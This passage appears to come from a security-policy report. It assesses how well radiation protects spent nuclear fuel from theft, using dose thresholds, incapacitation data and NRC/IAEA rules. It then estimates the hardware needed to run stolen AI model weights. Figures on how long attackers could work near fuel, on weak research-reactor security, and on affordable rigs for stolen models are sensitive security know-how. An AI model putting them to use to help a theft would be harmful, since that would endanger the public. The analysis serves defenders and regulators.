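Each doubling of the threshold or halving of the dose rate brings the crossing date forward by about 30 years. The table applies this to the pressurised water reactor assembly in the Livermore study, which gave off 788 rem per hour after 50 years. The last column halves the dose rates, in line with the newer calculation.

| Threshold (rem per hour at 1 metre) | Years above it, Livermore dose rates | Years above it, dose rates halved |
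|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 110 |
| 200 | 110 | 80 |
| 500 | 70 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 15 |
| 10,000 | under 10 | under 10 |

The 15-year figure is the least certain, because caesium-137 does not account for all the radiation at that age. The last row comes from Durán and colleagues, who used 10,000 rem per hour because researchers had linked that dose rate to stopping a person within minutes. They found that power reactor fuel would drop below that rate during the first decade.

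With a threshold of 1,000, the credit would lapse while the fuel is still in ordinary storage, instead of outlasting the reactor. With the lower dose rates, an assembly like this one would already have lost the credit if it had left the reactor before about 2011.

Research reactors would have much less time. Dalnoki-Veress calculated that typical flat-plate fuel stays above 1,000 rem per hour for less than five months, even after more than four months of irradiation at fairly high power. He recommended removing irradiated fuel from the site within about five months, or sooner if possible. An operator with nowhere to send the fuel would have to pay for full protection instead.

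### What remains after the radiation fades

An old assembly is still hard to steal and hard to use. The one that Pergreffi and colleagues modelled has a fuelled length of more than 3.6 metres and contains nearly half a tonne of uranium, so it would be difficult to move, and staff would notice it missing more easily than a small container. A thief would also have to separate the plutonium chemically from everything else. The mix of isotopes in that plutonium is less convenient for a weapon-maker than the mix in plutonium that states make for weapons.

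In 1994, while studying what to do with plutonium from dismantled nuclear weapons, the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a "spent fuel standard" that considers these barriers together. As Durán and colleagues summarise it, a disposal method should make that plutonium "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel. The Academy explained in 1995 that the bulk, composition and radiation of spent fuel are all appreciable barriers to theft or diversion.

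The standard covers more of the obstacles a thief would face than a dose rate does, but it is harder to turn into a rule. It compares one material with another and gives no formula for weighing bulk against radiation. When the material being judged is old spent fuel, the standard also needs a reference age. Otherwise the comparison is circular, because the reference material's radiation is fading too. According to Pergreffi and colleagues, the Academy did use a dose rate, the familiar 1 sievert per hour at a metre, to judge when the plutonium in an assembly was unattractive to thieves.

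The value of the other barriers depends on who wants the material. A later method for applying the standard assessed them against three threats: the country that holds the plutonium, theft by another state, and theft for a non-state group. A government with cranes and a reprocessing plant can easily move the bulky material and chemically separate the plutonium, while a small group might be unable to do either. In 2011 Durán and colleagues planned to use this method for fuel in long-term storage.

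The radiation and chemical barriers also partly overlap, since chemical separation is difficult partly because it needs shielding. As the caesium decays and the radiation weakens, separation needs less shielding and becomes easier, although the chemistry stays the same. The isotopic mix adds little under present rules, because neither the IAEA's category thresholds nor the NRC formula treats ordinary reactor plutonium more leniently on account of its isotopes.

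Research reactor fuel has fewer barriers besides radiation. The elements in the Argonne model have a fuelled length of only 60 cm, so their bulk provides little protection. Uranium that started at 93 percent enrichment is still highly enriched after the reactor has burned 40 percent of its uranium-235. Once this fuel stops being self-protecting, which may happen within 4 to 15 years of discharge, the main barrier left is chemical separation.

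### Plutonium mixed with other elements

Reprocessing removes most of these barriers at once. Some methods would leave the plutonium mixed with other elements from the spent fuel, and supporters have argued that this makes the product resistant to theft and weapons use. The US Department of Energy made this claim about methods it was developing under its Advanced Fuel Cycle Initiative, launched in 2003.

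Kang and von Hippel (2005), in *Limited Proliferation-Resistance Benefits from Recycling Unseparated Transuranics and Lanthanides from Light-Water Reactor*, tested the claim by calculating dose rates. They first considered plutonium left mixed with the other transuranics (elements heavier than uranium, such as neptunium, americium and curium). One kilogram of this mixture, from fuel with a burnup of 53 megawatt-days per kilogram that had cooled for 20 years, produces a dose rate of about 0.05 rem per hour at a metre. The self-protection threshold is roughly 1,900 times higher. A worker could stand a metre from the kilogram for nearly 100 hours before reaching the US annual dose limit.

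They then added lanthanides, a group of fission products that one method, pyroprocessing, leaves with the plutonium. Only two of them emit enough radiation to matter:

- Cerium-144, with the short-lived praseodymium it turns into, would bring a kilogram of the mixture to about 820 rem per hour at the moment of discharge. Its half-life is only 0.78 years. Putting that in place of 30.1 in the formula gives 2.4 years to reach the threshold, which agrees with the "little more than two years" that Kang and von Hippel report.
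- Europium-154 would contribute about 230 rem per hour at discharge and has a half-life of almost nine years, so it could keep the mixture above the threshold for about a decade. But pyroprocessing removes europium.

An Argonne paper supporting pyroprocessing instead assumed that a plant beside a fast reactor would recycle fuel only 100 days after discharge. It calculated a dose rate of 400 rem per hour at a metre from 10 kg of the product. Kang and von Hippel accepted that cerium-144 could provide a short-lived barrier in such a plant. But the existing stock of US power reactor fuel had already cooled for more than a decade on average, so it contained almost no cerium-144.

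## Testing the radiation barrier against attackers who accept the dose

Even if spent fuel stays above 100 rem per hour for a century, that helps only if the dose rate keeps people from taking it. Radiation can frighten thieves off, kill them weeks later, or make them too ill within minutes to finish the theft. These effects require very different doses, and a thief who expects to die in the attempt may care only about the risk of collapsing before finishing.

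### Doses and the time they take

Fear depends on what people believe about radiation, so no dose rate is certain to frighten attackers. Death and incapacity depend mainly on the dose to the whole body. In their Los Alamos study, Koelling and Barts reproduced a table of the effects expected from a dose received over a short time. Some of its entries are below, in roentgens, an older unit roughly equal to the rem for gamma rays.

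| Dose | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 | Nothing obvious, perhaps minor changes in the blood |
| 80 to 120 | Nausea and vomiting for about a day in 5 to 10 percent of people, some fatigue |
| 270 to 330 | Nearly everyone vomits on the first day; about 20 percent die within two to six weeks |
| 400 to 500 | Everyone vomits on the first day; about half die within a month |
| 1,000 | Everyone vomits within an hour or two; probably nobody survives |
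| 5,000 | Almost immediate incapacity; everyone dies within a week |

At the self-protection threshold, a person needs four and a half hours to receive 450 rem, the older estimate of the dose that kills about half of those exposed. Koelling and Barts noted that by 1980 specialists had come to accept 500 to 600 rem instead, which would take five to six hours. Dividing the dose by the dose rate gives the times for other cases:

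| Total dose | At 100 rem per hour | At 1,000 rem per hour | At 10,000 rem per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rem (nausea in a few people) | 1 hour | 6 minutes | under 1 minute |
| 450 rem (about half die within a month) | 4.5 hours | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2,500 rem (low estimate for rapid incapacity) | 25 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 8,000 rem (lasting incapacity) | 80 hours | 8 hours | 48 minutes |

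These figures are for someone standing a metre from the fuel. The dose builds up faster at closer range, but the body repairs some of the damage during exposure, so a dose spread over many hours does less harm than the same dose received all at once. Both corrections are small compared with the gap in the first column. At the threshold dose rate, a person would have to stay beside the fuel for about a day to receive even the lowest dose that researchers associate with rapid incapacity.

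### The dose a thief would receive

Koelling and Barts estimated that a careful thief stealing a bomb-sized quantity of research reactor fuel that only just met the 100 rem test would most likely receive a total dose of 50 to 100 rem. According to the table above, that dose would make at most about one person in ten sick for a day. They concluded that the threshold might deter people psychologically but would not physically stop them, and that the number had "no physical basis".

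The estimate is for one nominal reactor, and the two authors stressed how much real sites differ. Many fuel elements give off more than the minimum radiation, and some buildings would keep a thief near the fuel for longer. They thought these two effects together could conceivably raise the total dose to about 1,000 rem. They had deliberately chosen assumptions that gave low doses, which is the cautious choice for a security study.

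All else equal, the total dose rises in proportion to the dose rate. Fuel at 1,000 rem per hour would give a careful thief 500 to 1,000 rem, which would probably be fatal, but Koelling and Barts judged that even 1,000 rem would leave the thief able to finish the theft. Fuel at 10,000 rem per hour would give 5,000 to 10,000 rem, and they expected the radiation itself to stop someone only in that range.

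### How large a dose stops a person working

Nobody can run this experiment on people, so Koelling and Barts turned to accidents. They drew on a review of criticality accidents, in which nuclear material briefly sustains a chain reaction and releases a burst of radiation. In several of them, people carried on after doses that would kill them:

- At Los Alamos in 1945, a worker received about 800 rad while stacking material around a plutonium core. He took the stack apart again, which stopped the reaction, and died 28 days later.
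- At Los Alamos in 1946, a man demonstrating a similar assembly received about 900 rad. He remained able to function at first and died after nine days.
- At Vinča in Yugoslavia in 1958, six workers received an estimated 400 to 1,100 rad. None of them collapsed immediately, and only the one with the highest dose died.
- At a uranium scrap plant at Wood River Junction in 1964, a worker received about 10,000 rad. The accident knocked him to the floor, but he got up and ran 200 yards to an emergency building. He died 49 hours later.

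In a fifth case, at Los Alamos in 1958, a worker received about 12,000 rad, and it is unclear from the record whether the worker could function afterwards.

These cases show that a fatal dose can leave someone capable of physical effort, but they are a poor guide to exactly how large a dose would incapacitate an attacker. The bursts included neutrons and lasted a fraction of a second, whereas spent fuel gives off mostly gamma rays at a steady rate. The dose estimates may also be wrong. Four of the Vinča survivors were estimated to have received 700 rad or more, which should have killed most of them. Either the specialised blood transfusions that doctors gave the group worked unusually well, or the estimates were too high.

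Koelling and Barts also used military research, as reported in a 1978 *Scientific American* article on the neutron bomb. US government tests on mammals suggested that 8,000 rad would incapacitate a person within five minutes, and that the person would stay incapacitated until dying a day or two later. A dose of 3,000 rad would also incapacitate within five minutes, but the person might partly recover within half an hour and live for another four to six days. NATO planners had begun to count 2,500 to 3,500 rad as enough, because a temporary collapse might be all they needed on a battlefield.

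A temporary collapse may not be enough to protect nuclear material, because an attacker who recovers after half an hour can carry on unless guards have arrived. Koelling and Barts therefore put the requirement at several thousand rem per hour at least, and at about 10,000 to be reasonably sure.

A 2005 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of research reactor fuel reached a similar figure. According to a 2010 summary by Durán and colleagues, everyone exposed to 2,500 rad or more appears to become incapacitated within minutes. The study found that a dose rate of 10,000 rad per hour at one metre significantly impaired a thief's performance and gave "limited self-protection". It concluded that research reactor fuel at the current threshold has no self-protection against a committed terrorist.

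The Oak Ridge method treated incapacity as a gradual loss of working ability. Dalnoki-Veress gives its condition for self-protection as

$$\varepsilon(T) \times T < S$$

Here $S$ is the time a healthy person needs for a task, $T$ is the time the exposed person spends on it, and $\varepsilon(T)$ is the exposed person's working efficiency, between 0 and 1. Someone working at half efficiency for an hour does half an hour's normal work. The radiation protects the material if the exposed person's efficiency falls to zero before they can finish the task.

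By this definition, whether a dose rate is self-protecting depends on how long the task takes. A dose rate that would stop a long job might have no effect on a short one. The fixed number in the rules is therefore hard to defend as a measure of incapacity, even if regulators raised it. They would also have to know how long a theft takes at each site, and a change to the building could alter whether the fuel is self-protecting even if the fuel stayed the same.

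Los Alamos did not recommend a threshold of 10,000 rem per hour, despite its finding. Almost no research reactor could have kept its fuel at that level, so Koelling and Barts concluded that the NRC had to base its rule on deterrence or detection. Their argument is about what reactors can do, and it gives no reason to think that deterrence works on the people the NRC was worried about.

### Attackers who expect to die

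Denton had those people in mind when he judged in his 1979 memo that the threshold no longer suited the threat. He reasoned that several people would share the dose, could bring equipment to reduce it, and might be so dedicated that a dose "would be immaterial".

Committed attackers can overcome their fear of radiation and of dying later, but a dose of 8,000 rad would still incapacitate them. A high enough threshold would therefore answer that part of Denton's objection. It would be less effective against attackers who share the exposure or use equipment, because both lower each person's dose whatever the threshold is.

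NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky was blunter in 1982, calling the number meaningless and "useless as a deterrent to any serious terrorist". Lyman and Kuperman quote him in *A Reevaluation of Physical Protection Standards for Irradiated HEU Fuel* (HEU is highly enriched uranium). In 1984 the NRC announced that it would re-examine the technical basis for the exemption, including whether radiation justified so much less protection. Lyman and Kuperman, who worked at the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, were still asking it to finish that work in 2002.

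Writing a year after the attacks of September 11, Lyman and Kuperman argued that those attacks had overturned the assumptions about terrorism behind the security rules. NRC documents from the period when the agency wrote the rules expressed doubt that terrorists would want a weapon of mass destruction, on the assumption that they were unwilling to kill very large numbers of people. The documents also described attacking groups of more than a dozen as very rare. Lyman and Kuperman said that a dose of at most a few hundred rem would not deter people who plan to die. They wanted a threshold high enough to disable attackers before they could finish.

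The paper's dose figures come from Los Alamos, so it adds no separate measurement to the case against the threshold. It does add the argument about motive, which is hard to dismiss. The NRC now accepts the premise of that argument elsewhere in Part 73, where the design basis threat describes attackers as willing to kill or be killed. The radiation exemption in the same part does not distinguish those attackers from thieves whom the radiation would deter.

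The fifth revision of the IAEA's recommendations covers states whose threat assessments include attackers willing to die. It advises them to consider carefully whether to lower the material's category on the basis of radiation strong enough to incapacitate such attackers before they complete the act. But the category table still allows the reduction at 1 gray per hour, about a hundredth of the dose rate that Los Alamos and Oak Ridge associated with incapacity. A state that follows the advice therefore has to work out for itself how much radiation would be enough.

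A state can also avoid the question by leaving attackers who accept the dose out of its threat assessment. In *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, Bunn, Holgate and colleagues proposed that the next revision recommend that each state plan for every capability and tactic attackers have demonstrated in that country or nearby, as well as plausible new capabilities and tactics. If the IAEA adopted that wording, a state in a region with a history of suicide attacks would struggle to justify a radiation credit at the present threshold.

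Bunn and colleagues also describe a case from Belgium. Investigators of a 2014 sabotage at a nuclear power plant learned that two people with cleared access to vital areas had earlier left to fight for terrorists in Syria. Neither is known to have tried to take nuclear material, but the case shows that people willing to risk their lives for a cause can work at a nuclear site, where they learn how dangerous the fuel really is.

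### Protection at research reactors

The exemption would matter less if research reactors had strong security for other reasons. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2008), a report from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, gave reasons to doubt that they did. The United States then had 37 research reactors, of which the NRC licensed 33, including 27 on university campuses. The NRC had reviewed their security between 2003 and 2006 and decided its existing requirements were sufficient.

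Sandia National Laboratories, which the NRC had hired to help with the review, was less confident. Its analysis of several reactors found scenarios in which a small group of well-trained terrorists could succeed. The NRC replied that Sandia had assumed too much skill in the attackers and given too little credit to responders. GAO largely sided with Sandia, called some of the NRC's assumptions questionable and recommended a reassessment using a wider range of expert opinion. The NRC disagreed with several parts of GAO's report.

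The first responders to an alarm were armed at most of the licensed reactors that GAO visited, but at a few they were unarmed campus police. The NRC did not require background checks on research reactor staff with unescorted access until 2007, when it ordered fingerprinting and FBI criminal checks.

GAO's dispute with the NRC was mostly about sabotage and how much radioactivity an attack might release, so it doesn't test the 100 rem threshold. It still bears on the credit, because an owner who relies on radiation to deter thieves needs other protection in case that fails, and GAO found that the NRC and its own contractor could not agree on how good that protection was.

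The rules are light partly because the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors that will protect the public and national security, so that research can flourish. Lyman and Kuperman report that in 1984 the NRC's staff proposed that owners of any reactor relying on the radiation exemption should prepare a full Category I security plan in case its fuel stopped qualifying. The proposal was modest because it would have left the exemption in place, but the NRC never adopted it.

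### People who have taken strong sources

People have taken objects that were more radioactive than the self-protection threshold. In September 1987, two scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia removed a caesium-137 source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic without knowing what it was. Unshielded, it gave off roughly 450 rad per hour at a metre, more than four times the threshold. Four people died within weeks, and about 250 were contaminated.

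In December 2013, thieves in Mexico stole a truck carrying an old hospital source of cobalt-60. The police found the source a few days later, outside its shielding. The thieves seem to have wanted the truck and not to have known what was in it.

Neither case involved nuclear fuel or people who knowingly accepted the dose, so they cannot settle the argument about suicidal attackers. They do show that radiation strong enough to qualify for the exemption does not reliably keep people away. Radiation is invisible and causes no pain at first, so it deters only people who know it is there, and those who died in Goiânia had received deadly doses before they knew.

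Koelling and Barts argued that anyone clever enough to carry out the theft must also be clever enough to learn the radiation level and its effects on the body. Such a person could find out that 50 to 100 rem is survivable and usually causes no more than a day's sickness. At the threshold, then, the radiation best deters people who know it is dangerous but don't know how to calculate the dose.

### Arguments for keeping some credit

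Uncertainty might still deter some informed attackers. Koelling and Barts noted that a storage area usually holds fuel elements with different histories, some very radioactive and others much weaker. A group could not be sure what total dose to expect or how each member would react to it. They also cited the public alarm over even tiny releases from power plants and thought that thieves would feel some of the same fear, but conceded that such groups had not seemed to feel it as strongly as the general public.

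The value of this uncertainty is hard to judge, because a theft that nobody attempts leaves no evidence of why. A regulator who grants credit for it as a barrier is relying on the attacker's ignorance, which owners reduce when they measure their fuel carefully and publish the results, as they may have to do for safety or research.

The case for power reactor fuel is much stronger, and Denton made it in the same memo in which he rejected the threshold. He thought that thieves would need shielded casks to steal such fuel without being seriously incapacitated, and that these casks were beyond the reach of even a determined terrorist group. In 2011 Durán and colleagues argued similarly, citing the fuel's size and heat as well as its radioactivity.

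Radiation alone does not protect spent fuel for long against attackers who accept the dose. By the Livermore dose rates, an assembly from a pressurised water reactor still gives off about 2,000 rem per hour at a metre after 15 years. Within about 15 minutes, a person there would receive a dose with an even chance of killing them, but reaching 2,500 rem would take more than an hour. After 50 years, at 788 rem per hour, it would take more than three hours. Lyman and Kuperman also said that even commercial fuel does not stay incapacitating for long after discharge.

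A second Oak Ridge study, from 2007, found that the dose rate 20 centimetres from power reactor fuel stays near 10,000 rad per hour for ten years. This doesn't contradict the finding above, because the dose rate at 20 centimetres is several times higher than at a metre. People would be that close only if they had to handle the fuel directly.

Radiation and bulk together therefore protect power reactor fuel from a committed group. The radiation makes shielding necessary, and the shielding adds many tonnes to fuel that is already too heavy for people to carry. Research reactor elements are small, so the case for counting radiation as protection is weakest for the fuel whose uranium is most useful for a weapon.

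Radiation can also help guards when it fails to stop a thief. Koelling and Barts found that a thief who took more care to limit the dose would need longer, and any delay gives guards more time to arrive. Radiation is therefore a useful addition to an alarm and a response force. But the delay is useless without them, so it is a poor argument for the American exemption, which removes the theft-specific requirement for both.

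### The Los Alamos alternatives

Keeping the rule unchanged, one of five options that Koelling and Barts compared, required no new work from the NRC but did burden the reactors. At the University of Virginia, staff had to replace the reactor core about three times a year to keep certain lightly loaded elements above the threshold. Each replacement occupied three people for a week and stopped research during that time. The replacements and the extra checks on the fuel cost about $30,000 a year in 1980 prices.

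Shipping the fuel at 100 rem per hour would also have exposed the staff to more radiation. In earlier shipments, the university had let its fuel cool first, and the highest dose to any worker was about 0.01 rem. At the higher level, exposures would have risen about a hundredfold, to around 1 rem. That was within the legal limit, but the workers would have received it for a deterrent that, according to the study, was unlikely to stop a serious group.

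A second option would have adjusted the threshold to the uranium in each element. Under the present test, an owner gets the same exemption for 5 kg of uranium in one piece as for 5 kg in ten pieces, provided every piece gives off 100 rem per hour. But a thief would have to handle all ten pieces and would receive about ten times the dose. Koelling and Barts proposed the formula

$$\text{threshold (rem per hour at 3 feet)} = 0.57 \times m \times E^2$$

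where $m$ is the mass of uranium-235 in the element in grams and $E$ is the enrichment as a fraction. Doubling the uranium in each element halves the number of elements needed for a given quantity, so the formula doubles the threshold and leaves the total dose about the same. The $E^2$ term relaxes the requirement for less enriched fuel, because a weapon would take more of it.

For an element with 165 grams of uranium-235 at 93 percent enrichment, the threshold would be about 81 rem per hour. For one with 500 grams at 70 percent, it would be 140 rem per hour. Across the twelve reactors Koelling and Barts examined, the thresholds ranged from 69 to 384 rem per hour, and eight reactors would have faced a higher threshold than before. They suggested a ceiling of, for example, 100 rem per hour to avoid making shipments more dangerous. With that ceiling, the formula could only have lowered the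 requirement. Because the formula started from the old threshold, a careful thief's most likely dose would still have been 50 to 100 rem.

The study's first choice was to set a minimum total dose that a thief would receive at each site. An owner could then have earned the exemption by adding doors and barriers, which keep a thief near the fuel for longer, instead of making the fuel more radioactive. But the minimum was hard to choose. The study considered minimums from 1 rem, enough to set off an alarm, to an incapacitating 10,000 rem, which would be very difficult or impossible for research reactors to reach. With any minimum well below the incapacitating level, protection would again depend on the attacker's wish to survive.

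The option that exempted irradiated fuel applied only if the fuel had produced at least 1.5 megawatt-days of energy per kilogram of uranium-235 during the previous 12 months, which would leave it at roughly 1 to 10 rem per hour at 3 feet. Owners could show that their fuel qualified from operating records, without measuring any fuel. All but one of the reactors that Koelling and Barts checked already ran enough to qualify. A dose rate of 1 to 10 rem per hour is negligible as a physical obstacle, but they argued that it would still make stolen fuel easier to find.

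Their second choice used that property. It would have exempted fuel if the owner could prove that moving it would trigger an alarm at a security force and that attackers could not override the alarm. One option was a radiation detector that reports to an off-site office and also raises the alarm if somebody tampers with it. Koelling and Barts contacted about a dozen manufacturers. Six replied, and two or three of those had devices that would need only slight changes. Each device cost about $2,000, a fraction of what Virginia spent each year to keep its fuel above the threshold.

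An alarm of this kind works whether or not the attacker is afraid, and it needs far less radiation than incapacitating the attacker would. The signal also lasts longer, because once caesium-137 provides nearly all the radiation, fuel that has just dropped to 100 rem per hour takes another 100 years to reach 10. With such an alarm, reactor operators would have had less reason to keep their fuel highly radioactive, which would have reduced both the dose to workers and the amount a saboteur could release. But an alarm only calls for help, so the owner would still need a force that could arrive in time and stop an armed group.

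## Estimating the hardware needed to run stolen weights

A defender who knows a model's size can estimate the compute barrier with a few multiplications. A thief needs enough memory to hold the weights, enough memory bandwidth to produce tokens at a useful speed, and enough processing power to do the calculations.

### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

A model needs memory equal to its number of parameters times the bits used for each. A trillion parameters take about 2,000 GB at 16 bits, a common precision for training, and 500 GB at 4 bits. This has to be fast memory, which costs far more than disk storage.

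Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read from that memory each second. To produce a token, they must read every weight that takes part in the calculation. They then do it again for the next token, which depends on the one before. This sets a maximum speed for a single request:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bandwidth}}{\text{active parameters} \times \text{bytes per weight}}$$

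Only active parameters count here, because most of the largest open models are now "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks (experts) but use only a few for each token. All the experts must still be in memory, since the next token may use different ones. This design therefore makes a model faster to run without reducing the memory a thief needs.

Processing each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the RAND preprint *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) describes the formulas for memory and arithmetic as well known. Measurements on an older data-centre chip largely agreed with these formulas.

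Either memory bandwidth or arithmetic can limit how fast a model runs. While the model processes its input, the chips handle many tokens together and can use each weight for all of them, so arithmetic is the limit. While it generates its answer, the chips handle one token at a time and spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so bandwidth is the limit. 9to5Mac's *Apple shows how much faster the M5 runs local LLMs on MLX* (2025) describes an Apple test in which a laptop chip with 28 percent more bandwidth than its predecessor generated text 19 to 27 percent faster.

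### An estimate for Mistral Large 4

Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so an open-weight model must stand in for them. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model uses four of its 128 experts for each token, plus one that is always active. Mistral AI's specifications, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), list 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Some earlier reports on the preview version gave 49 billion active.

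At exactly 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 525 GB, and the chips would read 26 GB for each token. A machine with a memory bandwidth of 800 GB per second could then generate at most 31 tokens a second.

The real 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. It averages 4.65 bits per weight because "4-bit" files keep some parts of a model at higher precision. If the same average applies to the active parameters, the chips read about 30 GB per token and the maximum speed falls to 26 tokens a second.

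Apple's fastest desktop workstation in 2025 had a bandwidth of roughly 800 GB per second. Its successor reaches 1.2 TB per second, according to Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026), which raises the maximum to about 40 tokens a second. But it has at most 512 GB of memory, too little for the official 4-bit version of the model. That configuration costs $22,299, according to Miller's *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Owners can link several machines and pool their memory, so two could hold the model for about $44,600.

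The other obvious choice is a data-centre server. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. The examples on the model's information page use eight. A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 GB of memory and a combined bandwidth of about 64 TB per second, and costs several hundred thousand dollars.

| | Two linked workstations | Server with eight B200s |
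|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,024 GB | about 1,440 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s in each | about 64 TB/s combined |
| Maximum speed for one request | 40 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
| Approximate price | $44,600 | several hundred thousand dollars |

The workstation figure assumes that the two machines take turns, each handling its own half of the model. The server would fall well short of its maximum on a single request, because its eight chips must keep exchanging partial results. 40 tokens a second is about 30 words a second, much faster than anyone can read, so a thief who wants answers to a few questions gains little from the server.

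### Working memory for long inputs

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For every token of input and output so far, it stores two lists of numbers in each of its layers, so that it does not have to process the earlier text again. This store is called the key-value cache. In a conventional design, its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

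where the heads are parallel units that look back over earlier text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 126 layers, 8 heads that store keys and values, and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 0.5 MB per token, or 52 GB for an input of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model released later that year, compresses its cache to about 0.07 MB per token, so the same input takes only 7 GB.

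Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. For an input of that length, a cache as compact as DeepSeek's would need 70 GB, which would fit beside the weights on the two linked workstations. A cache like Llama's would need more than 500 GB and would not fit. Anyone estimating the barrier for a closed model therefore needs to know how it stores its cache as well as how many parameters it has.

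Long inputs also take time to read. At 2 operations per active parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs about 104 billion operations for each token, or 10 thousand trillion for 100,000 tokens. A machine that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would take about three and a half minutes before writing its first word. The eight-accelerator server, at its theoretical peak of about 36,000 trillion, would take less than a second. (Comparing every token with the earlier ones adds further work, which this estimate leaves out.)

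A workstation is therefore better suited to short questions than to jobs that involve reading long documents or a lot of code. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, do a lot of such reading.

### Serving many requests at once

When handling a single request, the server with eight B200s would use only about 0.6 percent of its peak arithmetic, even at its maximum of 2,100 tokens a second, because its chips would spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Batching, or working on many requests together, lets the server read a weight once and use it for all of them.

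With a mixture of experts, the gain is small at first because different requests use different experts. The table shows the maximum for Mistral Large 4 on the eight-accelerator server, assuming that tokens are routed to experts evenly and independently. The figures account only for reading weights.

| Requests at once | Share of weights read at each step | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each request |
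|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 29% | 3,700 | 370 |
| 100 | 96% | 11,000 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 105,000 | 105 |

Going from one request at a time to 100 raises total output about fivefold. At 100 requests, the server already reads nearly all the weights at each step, so adding another 900 makes each step only slightly longer and raises total output almost tenfold.

The cache limits this gain. If each of 1,000 requests has 10,000 tokens of text, a cache as compact as DeepSeek's takes 700 GB. It fits on the server, but the chips have to read it at every step, which cuts total output to about 49,000 tokens a second. A cache like Llama's would take more than 5,000 GB and would not fit.

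A figure from NVIDIA supports the general size of this estimate. The company claims that one of its 72-accelerator systems, running a 675-billion-parameter predecessor called Mistral Large 3, produces more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt while giving each user 40 tokens a second. At that efficiency, an eight-B200 server, which draws about 14 kilowatts, would produce about 70,000 tokens a second. This is probably somewhat high, because it relies on a vendor's figure for a smaller model on a more efficient system.

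NVIDIA's figure also implies that each token takes about 0.2 joules. A billion tokens would then use about 56 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in two days. Electricity is a negligible part of the compute barrier for anyone who can run a model this efficiently.

The server would produce about 4 billion tokens a day at 49,000 tokens a second, while the two workstations, handling one request at a time, would produce at most 3.5 million. The server costs perhaps ten times as much but produces more than a thousand times as many tokens. The compute barrier therefore limits how much a thief can do with a model far more than it limits whether the thief can use it. How much output a thief needs depends on the intended misuse.

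### Models of other sizes

The same formulas give rough figures for other models. The parameter counts in the next table come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, with two exceptions. Mistral Large 4 uses its developer's figures, and the last row is a hypothetical model that shows the effect of size. All rows assume 4.65 bits per weight and enough linked machines to hold the model.

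| Model | Parameters, total / active | Memory for weights | Maximum speed at 1.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion / 18 billion | 190 GB | 115 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion / 40 billion | 440 GB | 52 tokens/s |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion / 52 billion | 610 GB | 40 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 930 GB | 42 tokens/s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 1,630 GB | 20 tokens/s |
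| Hypothetical closed model | 10 trillion / 500 billion | 5,800 GB | 4 tokens/s |

Kimi K3 would already be too large for one server with eight B200s, and the hypothetical model would need five. Closed models may well be in this range. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, Brundage guessed in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that it had "many trillions" of parameters, based on public speculation about GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that guess, but OpenAI knows the number. A developer can therefore estimate its own compute barrier much better than an outside regulator can.

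A model's size is a poor guide to its ability. On an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 and the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38, although GLM-5.3-Flash is less than a third of the size. A developer's small model might be more dangerous than its largest one and also easier for a thief to run, so any estimate of the barrier has to be specific to one model.

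### Why running costs so much less than training

For each token of training text, making a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. For a model with $N$ active parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the total is about $6ND$ operations. Producing one token after training takes $2N$, so the training compute would be enough to produce

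$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D \text{ tokens}$$

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to train and more to run, but the ratio stays the same.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens, which is in the range that developers have reported for recent large models. The compute used for training could instead run the model to produce 60 trillion tokens. A thief with one ten-thousandth of that compute could still produce 6 billion tokens, or about 4.5 billion words, as much text as 50,000 novels. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, a customer would pay $12,600 for that many tokens.

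The calculation leaves out several things that matter to a thief:

- **Memory.** Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA chips, according to Lautier. One ten-thousandth of that is less than half a chip, which could not hold the model. The thief needs at least the four accelerators that Mistral asks for, about a thousandth of the training fleet, though only for a short time. If training took 60 days, one ten-thousandth of the chip time would be less than six days on four chips.
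- **Efficiency.** Training commonly uses a third or more of the chips' peak arithmetic, while a single request on the eight-accelerator server uses less than 1 percent. Someone running one request at a time might get 50 times fewer tokens than the formula gives, or about 100 million instead of 6 billion.
- **Input and reasoning.** The 6 billion tokens include everything the model reads. They also include the long chains of intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer, so the number of useful answers may be far smaller than the number of words suggests.
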